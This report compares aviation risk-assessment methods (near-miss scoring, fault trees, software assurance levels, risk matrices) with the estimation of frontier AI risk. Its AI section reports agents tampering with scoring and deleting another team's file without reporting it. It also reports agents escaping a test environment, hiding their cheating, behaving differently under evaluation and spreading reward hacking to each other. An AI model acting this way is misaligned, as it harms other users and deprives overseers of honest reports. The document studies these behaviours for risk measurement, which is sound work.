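Suppose controllers record 50 close calls in 10 million flight hours, a rate of 1 in 200,000. If one close call in 1,000 would end in a collision, collisions should happen once in 200 million hours. The close calls are counted, but the 1-in-1,000 figure is usually a judgement, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the collision rate. It is unclear whether the FAA's cap on judgement applies to such an estimate, since an analyst could call it empirical on the basis of the 50 recorded events.

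The ARMS working group, a group of aviation safety specialists, developed a different way of using near misses that requires no likelihood estimate. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) describes how an airline applies it to each reported event. The analyst answers two questions. If the event had turned into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? And how effective were the remaining barriers, the safeguards between the event and that accident?

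In presenting the method, Nisula (2010) argued that safety work exists to prevent accidents, so an analyst should judge an event by the accident it could have become. For example, an aircraft that stops just short of the end of the runway has done no harm, but a low-speed overrun might have injured many people, and a high-speed one might have killed nearly everyone on board.

The answers lead to a score between 1 and 2,500. In the earlier example, an overworked crew descends towards an occupied runway and pulls up just in time. The credible accident is a collision with many deaths. In the group's standard grid, the event scores 2,500 if only luck prevented the collision, and 50 if effective barriers were still in place, such as a controller who was watching and had time to call the crew. Airlines can add up the scores over months to see whether an operation is becoming more dangerous. In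 that total, one escape by luck counts as much as 50 events in which effective barriers still protected against a potential disaster.

ICAO considers this method less subjective than guessing a probability, because the event has already happened and the analyst only has to assess what was left to stop it from becoming an accident. Judging a barrier's effectiveness is still partly subjective. ICAO also notes that the method assumes accidents follow a linear sequence of steps, and that nobody has reviewed it since 2010, because the working group no longer meets.

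The score is a weight for setting priorities and cannot be converted into a rate per flight hour. *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Chakib, 2021) stresses that it covers one event, not the risk from all similar events. To estimate future risk, the ARMS group designed a second method that multiplies four factors: how often something triggers the danger, how often the crew or equipment fails to stop it from escalating, how often recovery then fails, and how much harm follows. If a trigger occurs once in 10,000 hours and the two safeguards each fail once in 100 times, an accident happens once in 100 million hours. But these safeguards, like the two hydraulic channels, can fail from a shared cause. A crew too tired to avoid the danger is probably also too tired to recover from it, so once the first safeguard has failed, the second will fail more than once in 100 times.

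### How much flying would prove the target

Instead of using a fault tree, a manufacturer could try to show that an aircraft is safe by flying it for many hours without a failure. If a failure has probability p in each hour, the chance of n hours without one is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. Statisticians commonly rule out values of p that would make such a record less likely than 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, these are the values for which pn is greater than about 3. After n hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n.

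Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. US airlines together fly 18 million hours a year, so they would need 167 years. A manufacturer with 1,000 test aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need more than 800 years. A single failure would lengthen the test, and any important change to the design would mean starting again.

The overall allowance for systems, 1 in 10 million per flight hour, is much easier to check. Checking it takes 30 million flight hours without an accident caused by system failure, or about 20 months of US airline flying. Service records can show whether a widely flown fleet meets this overall allowance, from which the target was derived, but not whether any single failure condition meets its share.

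They can also expose a bad calculation quickly. If a failure condition had a rate of one per billion hours, the chance of seeing it in the first 10 million hours would be only 1 percent. When it happens that early, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the analysis, such as a shared cause missing from the fault tree. Data are scarce for new technology, so the FAA asks manufacturers to build extra caution into the analysis or the design. They may relax it as evidence from service comes in.

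### Software gets a level instead of a probability

Software fails because its programmers did not foresee a situation or handled it wrongly, not because it wears out. It will fail in the same way every time that situation recurs, so two flight computers running the same program will fail together. A programming error is therefore an almost perfect common cause of failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli asked whether anyone could show that a program meets a target such as one failure in a billion hours. Testing the finished program would take far too long, for the reason above. Extrapolating statistically from the errors found during debugging would also require an infeasible amount of testing. The remaining option was to have separate teams write several versions of the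 program and use the output that most versions agree on. The small probabilities would then come from multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, as in the hydraulic example.

But multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently, and programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Butler and Finelli concluded that proving the versions independent enough would take as much testing as proving the reliability directly. Several versions may well be safer than one, but nobody can say how much safer at the level of reliability aviation needs.

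Regulators therefore ask how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and relies on "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors. The more severe the possible harm, the more rigorous the process. For software, the FAA recognises an industry standard, DO-178C, which has five levels.

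| Level | Worst effect if the software goes wrong | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision, with proof that it can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code required |
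| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

The objectives include tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and, at the higher levels, having someone other than the author check much of the work. The level depends only on how severe a failure would be, so the manufacturer doesn't have to estimate how likely the software is to fail.

The standard attaches no failure rate to any level, and it warns engineers against using a level as one. Level A software has gone through more checks than Level B software, so engineers can reasonably expect it to contain fewer errors, but they cannot use "Level A" as a failure probability in a fault tree. When a manufacturer calculates that a computer-controlled system will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, the figure covers the hardware but not the software. The case for the software's safety rests on the quality of its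 development process.

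## Why likelihood is hard to estimate for frontier AI

Aviation regulators do not try to assign a failure probability to flight software, and assigning one to a frontier AI model is even harder. Developers train the model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot trace each requirement to the code that implements it. How much harm the model does also depends on what people try to do with it. Developers still need some estimate of likelihood to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the Code requires one. They can now count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they occur.

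### Misbehaviour, incidents and catastrophes

People often confuse how often a model misbehaves with how often this leads to an incident, or with how often an incident becomes a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes depends on all three, and on how much the model is in use:

catastrophes per year = runs per year × misbehaviours per run × incidents per misbehaviour × catastrophes per incident

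A run is one attempt by the model at a task. When a criminal misuses a model, "misbehaviour" means that the model helps with a request it should have refused.

Testers can measure misbehaviours per run. The AI security startup Gray Swan measures cheating with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which tests agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

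| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Each model's cheating rate is an average over scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, so a customer whose tasks offer fewer shortcuts would probably see less cheating.

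Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has counted cheating in its cybersecurity tests, using an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8 percent. AISI treats such rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly warns that its own counts reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

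Incident counts are also starting to appear. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported that month. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This was the kind of cheating Gray Swan measures, and it did damage outside the test. To calculate a rate from these 19 cases, an analyst would need the number of runs in the same period and some assurance that OpenAI had noticed every incident.

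A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has the same gap. It contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, gathered from public posts and sorted with a language model. It rates 40.7 percent as negligible and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports. Users rarely post about an agent that did its job or made a trivial mistake, so severe cases are probably over-represented, though companies also have reasons to keep their worst incidents quiet.

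There is no record of the last step, from incident to catastrophe. None of OpenAI's 19 cases was a catastrophe. Even if they were a random sample of incidents, the statistical bound used for failure-free flying would show only that fewer than about 15 percent of such incidents become catastrophes.

Risk therefore doesn't necessarily fall when models cheat less often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm. If a new model cheats a tenth as often but each instance is 20 times as likely to cause an incident, the expected number of incidents doubles.

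Cheating may still be a useful warning sign. Cawley (2026) quotes this argument in the title of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA also cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This is a reason to worry about a model with a high cheating rate, but it doesn't show how many of the model's cheats would lead to an incident.

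### Obstacles to a usable rate

Airlines divide accidents by flight hours, but AI has no equally accepted unit. A run may be a one-line correction or a day's work with thousands of actions. Gray Swan counts cheating per run but jailbreaks per attempt. It reports that in public red teaming, in which outsiders try to break a model's safeguards, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts. Of those people, 1,179, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once. An analyst who wants to know how many criminals would get through needs something closer to the per-person rate.

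Estimating how often a model causes harm also requires a denominator, the amount the model is used, and this is often missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes data on where and how people use models as limited and often pieced together from surveys and voluntary reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have released some anonymised usage statistics.

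Historical data are sparse or absent for unlikely but very severe harms, and Ziosi and colleagues single out loss of control as a risk without a relevant history. Public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and are hard to combine. Aviation engineers can estimate the likelihood of events that have never happened from the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Nobody has measured most of the corresponding rates for AI, such as the share of would-be poisoners who give up when a model refuses to help.

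Unlike metal fatigue, attackers also adapt. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt has a 2.9 percent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 24. But an attacker who learns from each refusal might need fewer attempts, and the developer might block an attacker's account before the 24th. Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it, so a rate based on its earlier attacks may no longer apply.

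New models arrive before anyone can build up a record for the old ones. Gray Swan lists five from Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, whereas an airliner type can fly for decades. Pooling data across generations of models can be misleading because their abilities can change abruptly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to break into a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in AISI's cheating study that July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A likelihood estimate based on GPT-5.6 Sol's record would have been badly wrong for GPT-6.2 Astra.

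Copies of one model share the same flaws, as two flight computers with the same program do. A prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably defeat the others', so failures can cluster in ways that an average failure rate doesn't show. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw the system accept a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, and among those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34 percent still copied it.

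In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If two neighbours each cheated independently 2 percent of the time, both would cheat in 1 case in 2,500. If the second cheats 44 percent of the time once the first has, both cheat in about 1 case in 114. An analyst who assumed independence would understate the joint risk by a factor of 22.

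Finally, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) treats this "evaluation deception" as a risk that cuts across the others. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Running more tests does not correct the error, because it only measures the behaviour under test more precisely. AISI found that models did not always admit to cheating when asked, and that reading their written reasoning did not expose every case. Tests can also exaggerate the danger. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its network test, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.

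### Ways to estimate without a record

Researchers cannot estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe by counting past ones, so they break the path to it into steps, much as engineers do in a fault tree. A scenario model multiplies the number of people who might attempt an attack by how often they try, the chance of success at each step, and the harm if all the steps succeed.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of such a model, with arrows showing which probabilities depend on which. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model can write working attack code. With that ability, it would get an attacker into a given company 40 percent of the time, and without it 10 percent:

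0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

If a new test raises the 30 percent to 90 percent, the chance of a break-in rises to 37 percent, and the probabilities further along the arrows change too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks as a basis for risk thresholds, using data from sources such as benchmarks and red teaming. The diagram shows the assumptions, but someone still has to supply the 40 and 10 percent.

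Experts usually supply the likelihood estimates. In structured elicitation, each expert first gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The group then discusses the differences, and everyone estimates again in private. Writing down estimates before the discussion keeps the most senior or most talkative person from setting everyone's answer, but it cannot help if all the experts are wrong in the same direction.

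A human uplift study measures one link directly by giving some people access to an AI model and comparing them with others who work without it. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by half, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, so even 200 participants are too few to rule out that the model made no difference. Such studies are also expensive and cover only models that already exist, and researchers cannot realistically recruit government hackers to attack espionage targets.

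### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to combine several of these methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out its general procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that procedure to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, it estimates the yearly damage without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a future model able to solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

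They built the version without AI from crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To estimate what AI would change, they asked experts what would follow if a model could solve a particular benchmark task. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, because it required each expert to give 50 estimates, with reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts.

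The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Although the two groups largely agreed on probabilities, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

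Some results look like side effects of the method. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. Human experts also made mistakes. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline.

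### How nine steps widen the range

The ransomware scenario without AI shows where the uncertainty comes from. Murray and colleagues assume that ten criminal groups each attack 200 firms a year. In their model, scouting for targets and acquiring tools always succeed, so an attack can fail only at the other nine steps. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the last column shows how far apart the low and high products are after each step.

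| Step | Low | Most likely | High | High ÷ low so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a system that faces the internet | 25% | 60% | 90% | 4 |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% | 16 |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% | 58 |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% | 79 |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% | 127 |
| Gather files | 75% | 90% | 95% | 160 |
| Control the malware from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% | 200 |
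| Copy the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% | 258 |
| Encrypt the data and disable backups | 60% | 80% | 90% | 387 |

No single step has a range wider than a factor of 4.5, but their product runs from 0.11 percent to 43 percent, with a central value of 6.4 percent. For 2,000 attacks a year, that means between about 2 and 850 successes, with a central value of 128. Damage per successful attack, counting ransom and recovery, ranges from $350,000 to $1.9 million. Total damage is therefore between $0.8 million and $1.6 billion a year, a factor of about 2,100, even with the number of attacks held fixed.

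This exaggerates the spread if the errors are independent, because the nine values are very unlikely to all be at their lowest at once. Murray and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. With the simulated experts' figures for the best AI of October 2025, the chance of a successful attack ranges from 0.4 to 15 percent. Uncertainty about the number of criminal groups (4 to 58) and attacks per group (71 to 588) widens the range again.

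| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first row still spans a factor of 200. An expert who overrates small firms' defences at one step may overrate them at every step, in which case the errors are not independent. The researchers partly allow for this by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert, but they cannot correct an error that all the experts share.

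The central figure of $103 million a year with AI is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long tail of expensive outcomes, so the average is much higher. Multiplying the most likely values without AI gives almost the same figure, about $102 million, but this similarity doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

The researchers also assumed that attackers have full use of the AI, as if developers' safeguards did not work, and left out any improvement in defences. Both choices probably push the estimate up. On the other hand, they did not model extreme losses separately, and they doubt that experts can judge such losses by intuition.

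### Whether a poor number is better than none

Murray and colleagues publish their figures so that others can challenge the estimates. Two experts may both call a break-in "likely" when one means 55 percent and the other 90. Once they write down a number for every step, they can see where they disagree and look for evidence on that point. The researchers also argue that a developer who measures only a model's capabilities cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether that safeguard is enough. They say that aviation and nuclear power took decades to refine their methods, and that AI also has to start with imperfect ones.

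Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, concede that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may only give "a very broad plausible range". They still advise developers to quantify likelihood and impact, add qualitative assessments and a margin of safety, and accept "good, not perfect" thresholds. They reason that society should prevent intolerable harm before it happens, and good data on catastrophes would arrive only afterwards.

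Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can hide uncertainty and create a "false sense of precision", especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or divide up a budget. A board that sees "$103 million" on a slide may never hear of the $1.75 billion. People also tend to add up and rank numbers, and the doubts about each scenario are easy to lose once someone has added up nine of them.

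Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raise a more political objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of basing risk thresholds on speculative or unverifiable claims, and of taking over the decision about how much risk is acceptable, which they say belongs to democratic institutions. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends once the risk is quantified, and that society decides how much of it to tolerate. This argument allows numerical estimates, provided that outsiders can check them and that the people who calculate a risk do not also set the limit.

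Defenders can compare safeguards without knowing the total yearly damage. In the ransomware model, a safeguard that halves the chance of breaking in halves the damage, whether the total is $0.8 million or $1.6 billion. But deciding whether to accept a risk requires the total, or at least an upper bound on it. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year, SaferAI's range would include values above and below it. Murray and colleagues suggest using their results to set priorities and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

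A developer that calls an attack "unlikely" instead of giving a number is still making an uncertain estimate, and one that is harder to check. An AI developer could partly address this with its own version of the FAA's cap on judgement. It would publish the whole range of its estimate, state which steps rest on opinion, and base its decision on the high end until it has measured those steps.

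## How a risk matrix sorts risks into regions

Aviation organisations have to decide whether a risk is acceptable even when estimates of its severity and likelihood are uncertain, and they mostly use a risk matrix to do so. Analysts find the column for the severity and the row for the likelihood, and the cell where they meet belongs to a tolerability region, a band of risk that calls for a particular response. A manager can read the rating off a single page, but very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a worse rating than a larger one.

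### ICAO's five-by-five grid

ICAO's example matrix combines five severity classes with five likelihood levels. Each cell has a number for likelihood and a letter for severity, so 4B is an occasional event with hazardous effects.

| Likelihood | A: Catastrophic | B: Hazardous | C: Major | D: Minor | E: Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Frequent (likely to occur many times) | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
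| 4: Occasional (likely to occur sometimes) | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3: Remote (unlikely, but possible) | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2: Improbable (very unlikely) | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1: Extremely improbable (almost inconceivable) | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

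If a risk is intolerable (usually coloured red), the organisation must reduce it immediately or stop the activity. If it is tolerable (yellow), the activity may continue with its safeguards, though a manager may have to approve this and consider reducing the risk further (see "How the ALARP test works"). An acceptable risk (green) needs no more safeguards, but the organisation may have to keep checking that the existing ones work. No cell in the catastrophic column is green, even the one for disasters rated "almost inconceivable".

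In its 2023 guidance on the matrix, ICAO gives the example of an airline that parked its aircraft during the COVID-19 pandemic. The airline did not follow the manufacturer's instructions for long storage, and it furloughed many of the staff who kept track of maintenance. When the airline wants to fly again, ICAO rates the risk 4B, which is intolerable. The airline rehires staff, catches up on overdue maintenance, and flies each aircraft without passengers first. It then rates the risk again and finds it in the yellow or green region, depending on the safeguards. The airline may not count a safeguard until it is complete, so a training course does not lower the likelihood until the last person has taken it.

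In the same example, ICAO says that malfunctions on the first flight are very probable, yet it enters the likelihood as "occasional", the second-highest level. The result here would be the same at the highest level, because 5B is also intolerable. In the column for major effects, the same slip would have changed the rating from red to yellow.

The regions are also only an example. ICAO wants an organisation's top management to define its own and to write down any conditions. An airline might accept a 3C risk for only one month or 50 flight hours, or decide that no risk may stay in the yellow region once its safeguards are in place.

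### The FAA's 2023 grids

ICAO defines its likelihood levels in words, and their meaning depends on how much an organisation flies. Suppose a small operator flies 5,000 hours a year and has a hazard that would destroy an aircraft once in 100,000 hours, or once in 20 years on average. Its staff have probably never seen such an accident, so they could honestly choose "improbable", which ICAO's table also describes as "not known to have occurred". That puts the risk in 2A, which is tolerable. The FAA's order classes the same rate, one in 100,000 flight hours, as "frequent", the highest of its seven categories.

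The FAA defines all seven categories by probability per flight hour and plots them on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step down means a tenfold lower probability. On a linear axis one metre tall, six of the seven would fit in the bottom hundredth of a millimetre. The logarithmic axis is also continuous, so analysts mark a point at the estimated probability instead of just choosing a cell. A manager can then see whether a risk is near the top or bottom of its category.

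The FAA uses one grid for commercial aviation and another for general aviation, as it did in its 2017 order. The commercial grid covers large air transport operations and aircraft with ten or more seats. The general aviation grid covers the rest, including private flying, small commuter aircraft and crop-dusting. Since 2023 the two grids have used the same likelihood categories, but the FAA based the boundaries between their colours on different accident records. For the commercial grid, it used only the record of US airlines.

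Boundaries based on accident data are harder to dismiss as arbitrary than ones a committee drew by eye. But the data only measure how safe each kind of flying has been, so they cannot establish whether the public should be content with that level of safety.

The FAA's regions are also less strict than ICAO's names suggest. A red, or "high", risk requires mitigation, but the most senior managers may still accept it. A yellow, or "medium", risk is acceptable without further mitigation, although the responsible office must track it and should preferably reduce it as far as practicable. A green, or "low", risk only has to be documented and reported.

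### Placing one hazard on the FAA's grid

Suppose a part of aviation flies 10 million hours a year, and analysts expect a hazard there to cause an accident with three or more deaths once in 20 years.

1. Three deaths make the effect catastrophic.
2. Twenty years contain 200 million flight hours, so the rate is 1/200,000,000, or 5 in a billion per hour.
3. This lies between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million, so the likelihood is "extremely remote".
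4. If the hazard affects airliners, the analysts mark the point on the commercial grid. On the logarithmic axis, it is about 70 percent of the way up its category.
5. They plot the hazard's other effects, such as accidents that only injure people. If any point is red, the whole hazard is high risk. If none is red but at least one is yellow, it is medium.
6. They design safeguards where needed, estimate the residual risk and plot it again.

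A safeguard that prevented three-quarters of the fatal accidents would reduce the rate to 1.25 in a billion, which is still "extremely remote". The point would move down the axis, but a report that gave only the category would show no improvement.

Offices of the same agency have used quite different grids. The grid that the FAA (2013) issued for its Airports office had five likelihood levels. Catastrophic effects were high risk at every level except the lowest, where the FAA split the cell in two. Frequent events with minimal effects were low risk on that grid but are tolerable in ICAO's example.

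### Very different risks in the same cell

Two hazards can fall in the same cell of the FAA's grid even when one is hundreds of times worse than the other. For example, one hazard might cause 1.1 accidents per billion flight hours and kill 3 people in each accident, while another causes 9.9 accidents per billion flight hours and kills 300 people in each.

| | Deaths per accident | Accidents per billion hours | Expected deaths per billion hours |
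|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller risk | 3 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Larger risk | 300 | 9.9 | 2,970 |

Both risks are catastrophic and extremely remote, yet their expected deaths differ by a factor of 900. A factor of 9 comes from the range of likelihoods within the category, which the FAA's continuous axis would show. The other factor of 100 comes from the range of severities within the catastrophic class, which has no upper limit, and the grid does not show it.

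The best-known case against risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox. He notes that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, a problem he calls "range compression". He also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent.

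ICAO's grid shows why the share is so small. If each of two hazards is equally likely to fall in any of the 25 cells, they fall in the same region 37 percent of the time, and the colours do not rank them. Another 50 percent of the time, one is yellow and the other is red or green. These comparisons can be wrong, because a risk at the high end of a yellow cell may exceed one at the low end of a red cell. In the remaining 13 percent, one hazard is red and the other is green.

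Even those comparisons are reliable only if every red risk is larger than every green one. Cox calls this "weak consistency", and Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his argument, presents it as his answer to what can be salvaged from matrices. It requires that no red cell share an edge with a green one. Otherwise, risks just on either side of the edge would be almost equal, and a green risk near the edge's worse end would be larger than a red risk near its better end. ICAO's grid passes this test because yellow cells always separate red from green. Nobody can check further whether the grid is weakly consistent, because its rows and columns have no numbers.

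### Rankings that come out backwards

A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. If the larger risk in the table above had a rate of 0.9 accidents per billion hours, it would fall into the "improbable" category, one row below the smaller risk. It would still cause 270 expected deaths per billion hours, 82 times as many as the smaller risk. But a lower row cannot sensibly have a worse colour than the row above it, so no choice of colours would rank the two risks correctly.

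Such errors are most common when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose a company uses a two-by-two grid, divided at a 50 percent chance and a $5 million loss. A risk is medium if either its chance or its loss is above the dividing line, and low if neither is.

| Hazard | Chance in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty theft | 70% | $0.5 million | Medium | $0.35 million |
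| Flooded warehouse | 40% | $3.5 million | Low | $1.4 million |
| Factory fire | 5% | $7 million | Medium | $0.35 million |

The company would deal with the flood last, although the flood's expected loss is four times that of either other hazard. Tossing a coin to rank the flood against the theft would give the right order half the time, which is what Cox means when he says that matrices can be "worse than useless". Eight to Late notes that this pattern is quite common, and aviation has it too, since minor events such as scraped wingtips far outnumber crashes.

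Cox's objection to using the colours to divide up a budget would hold even if every ranking were correct. Suppose an airport has $1 million to spend. It could spend all of it on fixing one red risk, which would prevent 0.1 expected deaths a year, or it could fix four yellow risks for $250,000 each, with each fix preventing 0.05 expected deaths a year. Fixing the yellow risks would prevent twice as many deaths for the same money, but a risk matrix cannot show this because it does not include the cost of each fix.

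### Arbitrary scores and category widths

Many companies give each row and column a number and multiply the two to get a risk score. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, describes a study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 oil and gas industry papers that recommended matrices and demonstrated their use. A higher number meant a worse risk in 25 of the papers and a lesser risk in the other five. This choice can reverse the ranking of risks.

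When a matrix multiplies likelihood by severity, the ranking of two events can depend on which end of the scale is worst. If 5 is worst, a very likely event with trivial effects might score 5 × 1 = 5 and a moderately likely one with slightly worse effects 3 × 2 = 6, so the moderately likely event ranks higher. If 1 is worst, the same events score 1 × 5 = 5 and 3 × 4 = 12. The lower score is now the worse one, so the very likely event ranks higher.

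The numbers on such scales only put the levels in order, like places in a race, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, includes this arithmetic in a list of 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. ICAO and the FAA avoid this problem because each uses numbers for one axis and letters for the other, which can't be multiplied together. An airline that replaces the letters with numbers in a spreadsheet and multiplies the two scores brings the problem back.

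Thomas and his co-authors also varied the width of the categories and found that a small change could greatly alter the ranking. No scientific method exists for choosing the widths, so many practitioners use whatever is in their company's manual. Most of the 30 papers did not colour their cells consistently, and some had red cells that were less risky than some yellow ones. ICAO reports a similar problem in aviation, where consultants have sold the same matrix to several organisations without adapting it.

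### Tolerable risks that nobody adds up

A matrix rates each hazard separately. Suppose an airline industry that flies 10 million hours a year has 200 hazards in ICAO's cell 2A, each of which causes a catastrophic accident at a rate of 5 in a billion hours. Each hazard is tolerable and causes an average of one accident every 20 years, but together they cause an average of ten a year.

Nothing in the procedure would alert a manager who had approved all 200. The British regulators who set Concorde's target avoided this problem by starting with an overall limit and dividing it among an assumed 100 failure conditions. A matrix has no overall limit. The FAA's rule for a hazard with several effects has the same gap on a smaller scale, because a hazard with four yellow points is rated medium risk, the same as a hazard with one.

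Analysts can also lower a rating, deliberately or not, by splitting one hazard into several. If aircraft leave the runway 5 times in 100 million flight hours, and analysts list ten equally common causes as separate hazards, each has a rate of 5 in a billion flight hours. Each is then rated a full category lower on the FAA's scale, although flights are no safer.

### ICAO's own verdict

In April 2026, ICAO reviewed the matrix alongside other methods. Its *Safety Risk Management Methodologies* (2026) praises the matrix as simple and cheap, but acknowledges that users may rate a smaller risk above a larger one. ICAO considers the matrix suitable for simple systems, conditionally suitable for complicated ones such as a jet engine, and unsuitable for complex ones such as an airline's maintenance facility, where people and equipment interact in ways nobody can fully predict. So in the landing-gear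 case, the matrix might be adequate for assessing the gear but would be a poor tool for assessing the workshop that has to inspect it.

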